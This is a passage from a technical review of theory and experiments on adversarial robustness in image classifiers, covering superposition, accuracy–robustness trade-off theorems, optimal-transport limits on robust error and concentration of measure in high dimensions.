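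For a half-space, this is an equation between capability, measured as performance in noise, and vulnerability. But in general the theorem gives only an upper limit on robustness. A model with an error rate of 1% cannot have a median distance above 0.233, but the distance could be much smaller if its errors are scattered among the right answers, as they are in Model B.

These distances are small compared with the noise. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ typically moves it by $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 5.5$. A linear model that is wrong on 1% of these noisy images has an error at a distance of 0.23 from the original image, more than twenty times closer than a typical noisy image. Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are no closer than we would expect from the error rates in noise.

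They tested this on trained image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the model got 1% of noisy copies wrong. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most increases the model's loss, while keeping it within the budget. Most of the plotted points, each a median over 50 images, lay close to the line for linear models. The network that deviated most had undergone adversarial training, in which the training examples include attacked inputs, and its errors were further away than the line predicts. A separate comparison started from 1,000 noisy copies of each image, and there the five models studied were already close to the isoperimetric limit.

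Ford and colleagues support these comparisons with plots and descriptions but report no goodness-of-fit statistic, and individual images could fall far from the line. For a photograph of a panda, noise with $\sigma = 0.08$ produced the answer "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The half-space formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. For a CIFAR-10 image, the prediction was 0.081 and PGD found an error at 0.159, although the error rate they state for that image, 0.21% at $\sigma = 0.04$, would give a prediction of 0.115. PGD can also miss the nearest error, so the measured distances may be too large.

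An adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits was an exception to the pattern. It resisted small perturbations in the maximum norm, but it classified only 78.2% of images correctly under Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.3$, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Earlier research had found that it seemed to round the pixels to black or white, which makes it far from linear. The theorem still holds because it concerns $\ell_2$ distances from noisy images.

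The sign of the relationship also depends on the capability measured. Adversarial training improved a CIFAR-10 network's performance on images with Gaussian noise, but its accuracy was only 55.3% on images with the most severe contrast change, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary network.

### Features in superposition

The way networks store information is a more promising source for the claim. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". Many researchers think that networks represent features as directions in a layer, and that a layer can hold more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap. This arrangement, called superposition, works because most features are absent from any one input, so overlapping features seldom interfere with each other.

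Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that an attacker can exploit the overlaps. Superposition makes the output for a feature depend slightly on many other features, instead of on that feature alone, and an attacker can change all of them at once.

In a linear version of this set-up, it is possible to calculate how much the overlaps help the attacker. Let the layer have $m$ dimensions and store $n$ features along vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$ of length 1. If the features have strengths $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the layer holds $h = \sum_j x_j v_j$. The network reads out feature $i$ by projecting $h$ onto $v_i$:

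$$v_i \cdot h = x_i + \sum_{j \ne i} x_j\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. Now let an attacker change the feature strengths by a total of $\varepsilon$ in the $\ell_2$ norm. The readout is a linear function of the strengths, with weights $v_i \cdot v_j$, so the dual-norm formula applies. The attacker can change readout $i$ by exactly $\varepsilon s_i$, where the sensitivity $s_i$ satisfies $s_i^2 = \sum_j (v_i \cdot v_j)^2$. Averaged over all the features,

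$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i^2 = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i,j} (v_i \cdot v_j)^2 \ge \frac{n}{m}$$

The proof of the inequality uses the $n \times n$ matrix of overlaps $v_i \cdot v_j$. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to $n$. At most $m$ of them are nonzero, because the vectors have only $m$ dimensions. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which has its minimum, $n^2/m$, when $m$ eigenvalues each equal $n/m$. Dividing by $n$ gives the bound. Equality holds when the vectors form a tight frame, meaning they cover all directions of the layer evenly.

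Three unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another in a plane form a tight frame. Each pair overlaps by $-1/2$, so $s_i^2 = 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1.5$, which equals $n/m = 3/2$. For $n = 1000$ features in $m = 100$ dimensions, the mean squared sensitivity is at least 10, so the root-mean-square sensitivity is at least 3.16. If each feature had its own dimension, the sensitivity would be 1. Reading out along different vectors cannot bring the mean squared sensitivity below $n/m$, because the bound holds for any linear readouts that respond with strength 1 to their own features.

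This inequality comes closer to the saying than the other formulas do. In a layer of fixed width, storing more features at full strength forces the average sensitivity up. But the number of stored features is not a measure of performance on a task, and sensitivity is not an error rate. The number of features alone also does not determine vulnerability, because a network with 1,000 dimensions instead of 100 can store the same 1,000 features with a sensitivity of 1.

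The result also depends on where the attacker acts. Suppose the attacker adds a perturbation $\eta$ of size at most $\varepsilon$ directly to the layer's contents $h$. Readout $i$ then changes by $v_i \cdot \eta$, which is at most $\varepsilon$ because $v_i$ has length 1. The sensitivity is 1 whether the layer stores 100 features or 1,000, so it no longer depends on $n/m$.

Crowding can still matter to this attacker if the network has to choose the largest readout. With $n$ classes spaced evenly around a circle, an input on one class vector is $\sin(\pi/n)$ from the boundary with its neighbour. That distance is 0.71 for four classes and 0.43 for seven. It depends on the angle between neighbouring vectors and follows a different law from sensitivity. Neither calculation fully describes an attack on an image, because the attacker changes pixels and the earlier layers determine how far this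 moves the features or the layer.

The bound can fail for a nonlinear readout. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, the readout adds a bias, usually negative, and then applies ReLU, which removes small amounts of interference. Take the three vectors at 120 degrees, a bias of $-0.1$, and an input with no features present. An attacker with a budget of 0.05 can raise the number going into the ReLU by at most $0.05 \times \sqrt{1.5} = 0.061$, so the output stays at zero. If the feature is present with strength 1, the attacker can raise the output by the full 0.061. The bias therefore removes some of the sensitivity that the linear calculation predicts.

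*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that this protection works for ordinary inputs but fails against an attacker who coordinates many small sources of interference to overwhelm the bias. That is plausible if the attacker's budget is large enough, but nobody has used the argument to derive a bound like $n/m$ for nonlinear readouts in general.

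### Experiments on superposition

The first evidence came from toy networks that compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. Elhage and colleagues made the features rarer, which led the networks to store more of them in superposition. They then attacked each network with perturbations a tenth the size of the average input. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, because other explanations were also convincing.

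Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 30 networks, each storing up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. Using the same kind of attack, they found a correlation of about 0.99 between features per dimension and vulnerability. (Their printed formula divides by the number of features, but their description fits division by the number of dimensions, as in the original.) Changing how rare the features are also changes the test inputs, but Gorton and Lewis think this would weaken the trend rather than produce it.

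With a stronger attack based on gradients, vulnerability still rose overall but dipped where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. The linear calculation does not account for this dip, because two pairs of opposite vectors in a plane have a mean squared sensitivity of 2, the same as any other tight frame with two features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis suspect that, for the same amount of superposition, some arrangements of features are less vulnerable than others.

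These networks only reconstruct their inputs. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, gave small networks a classification task. The input contains evidence for each of $k$ classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The network has to pass the input through a layer of $m$ dimensions. The right answer can be recalculated after any perturbation, so an attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the right one.

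They prove that the most effective $\ell_2$ perturbation for raising one class's score over another's is proportional to the gradient of the difference between the two scores. PGD found nearly the same perturbations. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the agreement was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Replacing the linear readout with a ReLU readout hardly changed the results. But the formula holds for every linear network, including one without superposition, so it does not by itself establish superposition as the source of vulnerability. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, makes the same objection.

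Their comparison of different amounts of crowding is better evidence. It gives the following robust accuracies, in percent, at a budget of 0.2:

| Classes per dimension ($k/m$) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer with 2 dimensions | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| Layer with 5 dimensions | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

Robust accuracy falls steeply as the classes become more crowded. Some of the fall may occur because choosing among eight classes is harder than choosing between two. $k/m$ alone does not determine robust accuracy, because at three classes per dimension the wider networks are almost twice as robust.

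Crowding also helps explain why an attack on one network can work on another. Attacks transferred 5% of the time when the training data let networks arrange the classes differently, and 98% of the time when correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network.

The evidence from larger networks is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with a narrow layer inserted just before the final readout. For each successful attack, they measured how much the scores changed for classes other than the original and the target, and compared the pattern of changes across those classes with the pattern expected from the overlaps in the final readout. The table gives the correlation between the two patterns, along with the accuracies, when attacks can change each pixel value by at most 2/255.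 The boundary error is the difference between the two accuracies.

| Dimensions | Correlation | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 46.1% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 65.3% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.1% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 75.3% |

The correlations suggest that overlaps affect which perturbations work, but they do not explain how often attacks succeed. Going from 2 dimensions to 10 removed most of the overlap between the classes, but robust accuracy rose by only 2.3 percentage points. Boundary error rose because accuracy improved more than robust accuracy did. Accuracy on randomly corrupted images rose from 50.2% to 77.2% over the same range, and Stevinson and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that vulnerability is not simply a lack of capacity. They claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability,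 not that it is necessary. The earlier layers may contain superposition too, but this experiment measured overlaps only in the final readout.

Another approach is to make a network robust and see whether its superposition falls. In Gorton and Lewis's toy networks, adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension. They could not measure superposition directly in ResNet18, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, so they used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that try to break a layer's activity into separate features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. PGD attacks also activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features in the last stage of the network as clean images did. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition in a real network and observe the effect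 on robustness, so this evidence does not establish the direction of cause.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop features that an attacker can easily manipulate, so it has fewer features to store and needs less superposition. The dropped features did have more interference on average than those it kept. If the proposal is right, the fall in superposition could be partly a by-product of robustness rather than its cause.

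Gorton and Lewis argue that if superposition is a primary cause of adversarial examples, the trade-off is unavoidable, because a robust network would have to give up the extra capacity that superposition provides. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features a layer effectively holds, and found that adversarial training does not always reduce this number. On simple tasks, networks with ample capacity became robust by using more features, so robustness did not require these networks to represent less.

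## When does higher accuracy provably cost robustness?

Robust error is the sum of standard error and boundary error, but this equation doesn't show whether lowering one term raises the other. For some data, lowering one must raise the other, whatever the model. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues gave the best-known proof in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). They wanted to explain why adversarial training often makes networks less accurate on ordinary images. For example, training a CIFAR-10 network against attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 raised its accuracy under attack from 0% to 41.9%, but lowered its standard accuracy from 92.2% to 79.6%.

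### One reliable feature and many weak ones

In their data, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p$ (at least 1/2) and $-y$ otherwise. Each input also has $d$ weak features, which are independent Gaussians with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1. Take $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$.

The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. A classifier that uses this average is more accurate than one that uses the first feature, which matches the label 95% of the time.

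An attacker who can shift every feature by up to $\varepsilon = 2\eta = 0.06$ can subtract $0.06y$ from each weak feature, which changes its mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$. The weak features then have the distribution of the other label, and their average is right only 0.13% of the time. The first feature is always $+1$ or $-1$, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign.

The proof extends this to every classifier. Say that the weak features point to a label when they have the distribution that belongs to it. Two rates, each averaged over the two labels, describe how a classifier behaves:

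- $A$ is how often its answer contradicts both the first feature and the weak features when they point to the same label.
- $B$ is how often its answer agrees with the first feature when the weak features point to the other label.

Without an attacker, the weak features always point to the right label. With probability $p$ the first feature does too, and the classifier is wrong at rate $A$. Otherwise the first feature points to the wrong label, and the classifier is wrong at rate $B$. Its standard error is therefore

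$$\delta = pA + (1-p)B$$

Under attack, the weak features point to the wrong label. The classifier's rates $A$ and $B$ stay the same, because the altered features have the same distribution as genuine ones from the other class. With probability $p$ the first feature is right, and the classifier is right at rate $B$. Otherwise everything points to the wrong label, and the classifier is right at rate $A$. Its accuracy under this attack is

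$$pB + (1-p)A \;\le\; pB + \frac{p^2}{1-p}A \;=\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The inequality holds because $p \ge 1/2$, and the last step multiplies the equation for $\delta$ by $p/(1-p)$. Other attacks within the budget might do more damage, so the robust accuracy is at most $\delta p/(1-p)$. For $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19:

| Standard accuracy | Upper limit on robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99.5% | 9.5% |
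| 99% | 19% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

A classifier that uses only the first feature reaches the limit in the last row. At lower accuracies the formula rules nothing out, because its limit is above the standard accuracy, which robust accuracy can never exceed. The trade-off therefore begins only above an accuracy of $p$.

In terms of accuracy $C$ and robust error $V$, the result is $V \ge 19C - 18$. This gives the kind of bound a trade-off claim needs, a lower bound on robust error that rises with accuracy. A classifier can have a standard accuracy of 99.87% or a robust accuracy of 95%, but not both.

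A classifier can be far less robust than the limit allows, so the limit is still not an identity. Tsipras and colleagues prove this for a soft-margin support vector machine, a common way of fitting a linear classifier. When the weak features are slightly stronger ($\eta \ge 4/\sqrt{d}$), ordinary training produces a classifier with standard accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1%. Training against the attacker produces one that ignores the weak features and whose standard and robust accuracy are both $p$.

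The theorem covers all classifiers, however much data or computing power they were trained with, but only for this distribution and this attacker. If $p = 1$, the first feature alone gives perfect accuracy and perfect robustness. If the attacker's budget $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 instead of 0.06, the conflict between accuracy and robustness nearly disappears, because the classifier that averages the weak features keeps a robust accuracy of 97.7%.

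To see whether real images behave similarly, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten fives from sevens. Adding pixels weakly correlated with the label improved accuracy but reduced robustness. This supports the proposed mechanism but does not show that the theorem's assumptions hold for images.

### Two Gaussian classes

*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* finds the most robust classifier for a more standard kind of data. Each class is a round Gaussian cloud with standard deviation 1 in every direction, one centred at $\mu$ and the other at $-\mu$. A share $\pi$ of the inputs belongs to the class at $\mu$, and the attacker has an $\ell_2$ budget $\varepsilon$ smaller than $\|\mu\|$. The best classifier under attack is

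$$f(x) = \mathrm{sign}\left[\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\|\mu\|}\right) x \cdot \mu - \frac{q}{2}\right], \qquad q = \ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the most accurate classifier on ordinary inputs.

The proof starts from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Among all regions with a given probability, a half-space gains the least probability when widened by $\varepsilon$. Any classifier can therefore be replaced by one with a flat boundary, perpendicular to $\mu$, that does at least as well on both standard and robust error, so only the boundary's position remains to be chosen. The attacker pushes every input towards the boundary by $\varepsilon$, which has the same effect as moving each class centre towards the other by $\varepsilon$. The boundary with the lowest robust error is therefore the one with the lowest standard error for these shifted classes.

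If the classes are equally common, $q = 0$ and the best boundary is halfway between the centres for every attack budget. With $\|\mu\| = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, this boundary has a standard error of 15.9% and a robust error of 30.9%. No classifier can improve on either figure, so there is no trade-off, even though the attack nearly doubles the error.

Unequal classes do create one. Suppose that only 20% of inputs belong to the class at $\mu$, with the same distance and budget. The formula then gives these results, with the threshold measured along the line from $-\mu$ to $\mu$:

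| Classifier | Standard error | Robust error | Rare-class inputs missed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate (threshold 0.69) | 11.2% | 20.8% | 38% |
| Most robust (threshold 1.39) | 13.7% | 18.6% | 65% |
| Always answers with the common class | 20% | 20% | 100% |

The attack makes the classes harder to tell apart, so the most robust classifier gives the common answer more often. Most of the resulting loss of accuracy is on the rare class. The most accurate classifier is slightly less robust than one that ignores its input. But accuracy and robustness conflict only for thresholds between 0.69 and 1.39. Outside that range, moving the threshold towards it improves both.

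The drop in standard accuracy also shrinks quickly as the budget shrinks. In this example, reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.5 to 0.05 cuts the drop from 2.5 percentage points to about 0.01. *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) derives a similar rule for the loss function that training minimises. If this function is smooth and has a single best setting of the parameters, making a model as robust as possible against a small budget raises its ordinary loss roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$.

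With a third class, the best classifier can change more abruptly. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* gives an example with three Gaussian classes in a row, where the middle class contains 30% of the inputs and the outer classes 35% each. The most accurate classifier predicts the middle class for some inputs, but a classifier that never does so can be more robust.

A trade-off can also occur when the classes are equally common, if the attacker's norm does not match the spread of the data. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) proves that one classifier is best at every attack budget when the two match, as the $\ell_2$ norm does with data spread equally in every direction. With the maximum norm, the attacker can change every feature by $\varepsilon$ at once. An otherwise useful feature becomes useless if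 its mean is no larger than $\varepsilon$, so the most robust classifier ignores it.

For example, suppose one feature has mean $y$, another 100 have mean $0.1y$, and all have independent noise with standard deviation 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ in the maximum norm, the best classifiers are:

| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate (uses all 101 features) | 92.1% | 73.8% |
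| Most robust (uses only the first feature) | 84.1% | 81.6% |

As in the data of Tsipras and colleagues, the weak features improve accuracy together, and the attacker can change them together.

### Classes that lie far apart

Gaussian clouds have no outer edge, so inputs from different classes can lie arbitrarily close together. The nearest-class classifier of Yang and colleagues makes no mistakes, with or without an attacker, if inputs with different labels are always more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. They measured the following distances between training images with different labels, where distance means the largest difference in any pixel:

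| Dataset | Usual $\varepsilon$ | Distance required ($2\varepsilon$) | Smallest distance measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 |

The last two rows leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. They point out that Tsipras and colleagues' data do not meet the separation condition because Gaussian noise is unbounded.

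But the measured distances are weaker evidence than they appear. Suppose someone drew 50,000 inputs from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, with its 10,000 weak features, and measured them in the same way. For two inputs with different labels, the difference in each weak feature would have a standard deviation of 1.41. At least one of the 10,000 differences would be large, so even the closest such pair in the sample would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, while $2\varepsilon$ is only 0.12.

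The sample would therefore pass the separation test easily, even though no classifier with 99% accuracy on this distribution can have robust accuracy above 19%. A nearest-class classifier could be perfect on the sample only if it already had the label of every input, including the test inputs.

Perfect robustness on new images also requires assuming that the datasets represent everything that can occur. This may be reasonable for photographs, since their pixels are not independent noise, but distances within a dataset cannot confirm it. None of the networks that Yang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy above 53%. They attribute the shortfall to training methods.

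### The lowest robust error any classifier can reach

When some inputs from different classes do lie within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, it is possible to calculate the least damage that an attacker can do. Bhagoji and colleagues derived the formula, and Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, gave a simpler proof. For two equally common classes with distributions $p_0$ and $p_1$,

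$$\min_f\, \mathrm{err}_\varepsilon(f) = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 - D_\varepsilon(p_0, p_1)\right]$$

Here $D_\varepsilon$ is an optimal-transport cost, the lowest cost of rearranging one distribution into the other. Each unit of probability costs 1 to move more than $2\varepsilon$ and 0 to move any less or exactly that far. So $1 - D_\varepsilon$ is the largest share of each class that can be paired with inputs of the other class at most $2\varepsilon$ away.

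As in the example with uniform data, the attacker can move both members of such a pair to their midpoint, so at least half of the paired inputs produce errors. This establishes the lower limit. The harder part of the proof uses a duality theorem to show that some classifier reaches that limit. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the formula gives the lowest possible standard error.

The ten messages from the spam example illustrate the calculation with a budget of 0.5. The honest message at 4.8 can be paired with the spam at 5.3, and the honest message at 5.5 with the spam at 6.5. No other honest message is within 1 of any spam. Two of the five messages in each class therefore have partners, so $D_\varepsilon$ is 3/5 and the lowest possible robust error is 0.20. The filters with thresholds 4 and 5.9 reach this value, so a more complicated filter could not be more robust.

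The formula alone limits only robustness. To show a trade-off, we must check whether a filter with the lowest robust error can also have the lowest standard error, which is zero because all ten scores differ. A filter with zero standard error must flag the message scoring 5.3 but let through those scoring 4.8 and 5.5. The attacker can then change the filter's answer for all three messages, so the filter's robust error is at least 0.30. Therefore, no filter has both a standard error of 0 and a robust error of 0.20.

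For a trade-off to hold for all functions, the classes must come within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, and no single classifier can be best both with and without the attacker. Two equally common spherical Gaussian classes meet the first requirement but not the second when the attacker's changes are measured in the $\ell_2$ norm.

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the formula to 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. In the maximum norm, the classes were so far apart that the limits were of little interest. In the $\ell_2$ norm, adversarially trained networks had higher errors than the lowest possible, and as the budget grew, both the lowest possible error and the gap increased. Adversarial training no longer converged above budgets of 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10.

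Pydi and Jog report values above zero for these three datasets and SVHN, and conclude that perfect accuracy under attack is impossible even on the training images. This holds only if the attack budget $\varepsilon$ is large enough, because the lowest possible error stays at zero until $2\varepsilon$ reaches the smallest distance between classes. By Yang and colleagues' measurements, the CIFAR-10 training set reaches that point at $\varepsilon = 0.106$ in the maximum norm, more than three times the usual budget. At smaller values of $\varepsilon$, the training images do not force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

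The value for a sample can also be lower than the value for the distribution it came from. For the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues with $p = 0.95$, the lowest possible robust error is 5%. The sample of 50,000 inputs would give zero, because no two inputs with different labels would be close enough to pair.

### A trade-off that unlabelled data can remove

The trade-offs described so far remain even for someone who knows the data distribution exactly. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* studies another kind, which arises because a model learns from a limited number of examples.

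Suppose each input to a small linear model consists of three numbers, and the right answer is the sum of the second and third. The only training input is $(0, 0, 1)$, with the answer 1. Many sets of weights fit this example, and a common rule is to choose the one with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm, which is $(0, 0, 1)$. To make the model more robust, an engineer adds an altered version of the input, $(1, 1, 0)$, whose right answer is also 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$.

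The added example is correct, but it makes the model rely partly on the first number, which is irrelevant. Suppose the three numbers are independent with mean zero, and the first two have mean squares of 9 and 1. The mean squared error on ordinary inputs then rises from 1 to 2.5.

Robust self-training uses inputs without labels to prevent this. The engineer labels them with the standard model's predictions, then trains a new model to fit those predictions, the original examples and the altered examples. The first number varies widely across the unlabelled inputs, so a large weight on it would take the new model far from the standard model's predictions. The best compromise is $(0.1, 0.9, 1)$, which fits both labelled examples and has a mean squared error of 0.1, less than that of either earlier model.

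*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* proves that robust self-training, which uses unlabelled data, eliminates the trade-off in linear regression when the labels contain no noise. It also tests the method on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of perturbation. But unlabelled data cannot remove the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues proved, because it holds even for a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution.

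### Changes that alter the right answer

A model can also fail by not changing its answer when it should. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr et al., 2020) studies the conflict between this failure, called excessive invariance, and the more familiar failure of excessive sensitivity.

Suppose ordinary inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the right label is 1 for any number above 0.3 and 0 for the rest. An attacker can move each input by up to 0.4. A classifier with its threshold at 0.5 never changes its answer under attack, so its robust error is zero under the usual definition, which compares the answer with the original label. But when the attacker moves 0 to 0.4, the right label becomes 1 and the classifier still answers 0. A classifier with its threshold at 0.3 correctly answers 1 for 0.4, but that answer is a mistake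 under the usual definition, so its robust error is 50%.

No classifier can avoid both failures, because it must output either 0 or 1 at 0.4. Yet both classifiers are perfectly accurate on ordinary inputs, so the conflict is between two definitions of robustness rather than between robustness and accuracy. The conflict disappears if the budget is at most 0.3, because no allowed change then alters the right label. Budgets for images can be too large in the same way. Tsipras and colleagues used an $\ell_2$ budget of 4 to produce some of their altered MNIST digits, and note that changes of this size could turn an image into a different digit.

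## Does high-dimensional geometry make every accurate model vulnerable?

Another group of theorems derives vulnerability from geometry rather than from weak features or unequal classes. In a space with many dimensions, a set that contains only a small share of the inputs can lie close to almost all of them. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure. If a model's errors form such a set, the model is accurate, but a small change to almost any input it gets right can produce one it gets wrong.

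### How a small error region comes close to everything

The simplest case is a sphere of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, with every point equally likely. The squares of a point's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so each square is $1/d$ on average, and a single coordinate is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. In 500 dimensions that is about 0.045. Almost every point therefore lies near the equator, where the first coordinate is zero, whichever point we choose as the pole.

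If a hemisphere is enlarged to include every point of the sphere within 0.1 of it, the enlarged region covers 55% of the sphere in three dimensions and 98.7% in 500 dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions, it leaves out less than one part in $10^{21}$. An isoperimetric inequality shows that any other region covering half the sphere grows by at least as much.

For an error region with a smaller share $\mu$ of the sphere, the shape that grows least is a cap around one pole. A single coordinate is nearly Gaussian with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the cap begins at a height of about $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)/\sqrt{d}$ above the equator. Half of all points are closer to the cap than that. This is the half-space equation for random noise again, with $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{d}$. The largest possible median distance to an error, measured along the surface, is:

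| Share of inputs misclassified | $d = 3$ | $d = 500$ | $d = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.37 | 0.104 | 0.023 |
| 0.1% | 1.51 | 0.138 | 0.031 |
| One in a million | 1.57 | 0.21 | 0.048 |

On a sphere in three dimensions, all of a model's errors can be about a quarter of the way round from a typical input. In 10,000 dimensions, some errors must be closer than that, even if the model makes only one mistake in a million.

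The same calculation limits robust error. If $C$ is the model's accuracy on the sphere and $\varepsilon$ is the attacker's budget, then approximately

$$V \ge \Phi\left(\varepsilon\sqrt{d} - \Phi^{-1}(C)\right)$$

With $d = 500$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a model with 90% accuracy has a robust error of at least 83%. The minimum is 46% at 99% accuracy, 20% at 99.9%, and 0.6% at 99.9999%. This lower bound falls as accuracy rises, but proving the claim would require it to rise. At perfect accuracy, the inequality allows any robust error, including zero. It also holds for every function on the sphere, so it doesn't depend on how expressive the model is.

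### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this on artificial data. Each input is a random point in 500 dimensions, on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the model has to decide which sphere the point is on. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones.

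They then attacked it with a version of PGD that keeps each point on its own sphere, so the right answer never changes. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With an error rate of one in ten million, the average distance to an error could be at most about 0.23. When the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions, the same training produced networks on which the attack found no errors.

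The theorem limits the average distance, and it applies to any model that misclassifies some of the inner sphere. To see how close real networks come to this limit, Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 of them, with three architectures and five sizes of training set, and measured each at several stages of training. In every network, the average distance was close to the largest that its error rate permits. At a given error rate, the distance was much the same for an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters as for a far simpler one.

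An accurate model of these data need not be vulnerable. A classifier that measures the distance from the centre and puts its threshold at 1.15 is always right, and no change smaller than 0.15 can fool it. The simpler architecture, a "quadratic" network that squares its hidden values, can represent this rule. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients, and the network makes no mistakes if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, it reached a perfect solution. With a million examples, most of the coefficients fell outside this range, but their errors nearly cancelled on a typical input, leaving an estimated error rate of $10^{-11}$ or less. When Gilmer and colleagues continued training a network that started out perfect, its average loss fell further, but they could find adversarial examples after 1,000 steps.

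Concentration can even help a defender. In high dimensions, two random points on a sphere of radius $r$ are almost always about $r\sqrt{2}$ apart. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) uses this to build a robust classifier for the two spheres, where the inner sphere has radius 1. If we link every pair of points closer than a threshold slightly above $\sqrt{2}$, the inner points are nearly all linked to each other and the outer points have no links. A small perturbation doesn't change this pattern.

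### Theorems for models that make some mistakes

The argument extends beyond spheres. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) prove a version for any input space in which every set containing half the probability is close to most of the rest. They use the error-region definition of a successful attack.

The proof enlarges the error region in two steps. Suppose a model errs on 1% of a sphere in 500 dimensions. Adding all points within a distance of 0.104 of the error region makes it cover at least half the sphere, and expanding it by another 0.104 makes it cover 99%. In three dimensions, the same two steps could leave it covering only 4%.

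Many standard distributions have the required property, including Gaussians, the uniform distribution on a cube, and any distribution whose $n$ parts are independent. In the last case, changing about $\sqrt{n}$ parts is enough to defeat any classifier whose error rate is not extremely small. Mahloujifar and colleagues apply the same reasoning to training data. An attacker who replaces roughly $\sqrt{m}$ of $m$ examples with other correctly labelled ones can make a learning algorithm's occasional failure nearly certain.

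Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, makes the assumption about each class separately. A class must satisfy Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality, which limits how far probability has to move to turn the class's distribution into another one, according to how much the two differ in relative entropy. Gaussian classes satisfy it, as do classes spread evenly over a sphere. If $\sigma$ is the class's noise level, a classifier with error rate $\mu$ on that class has a critical budget of

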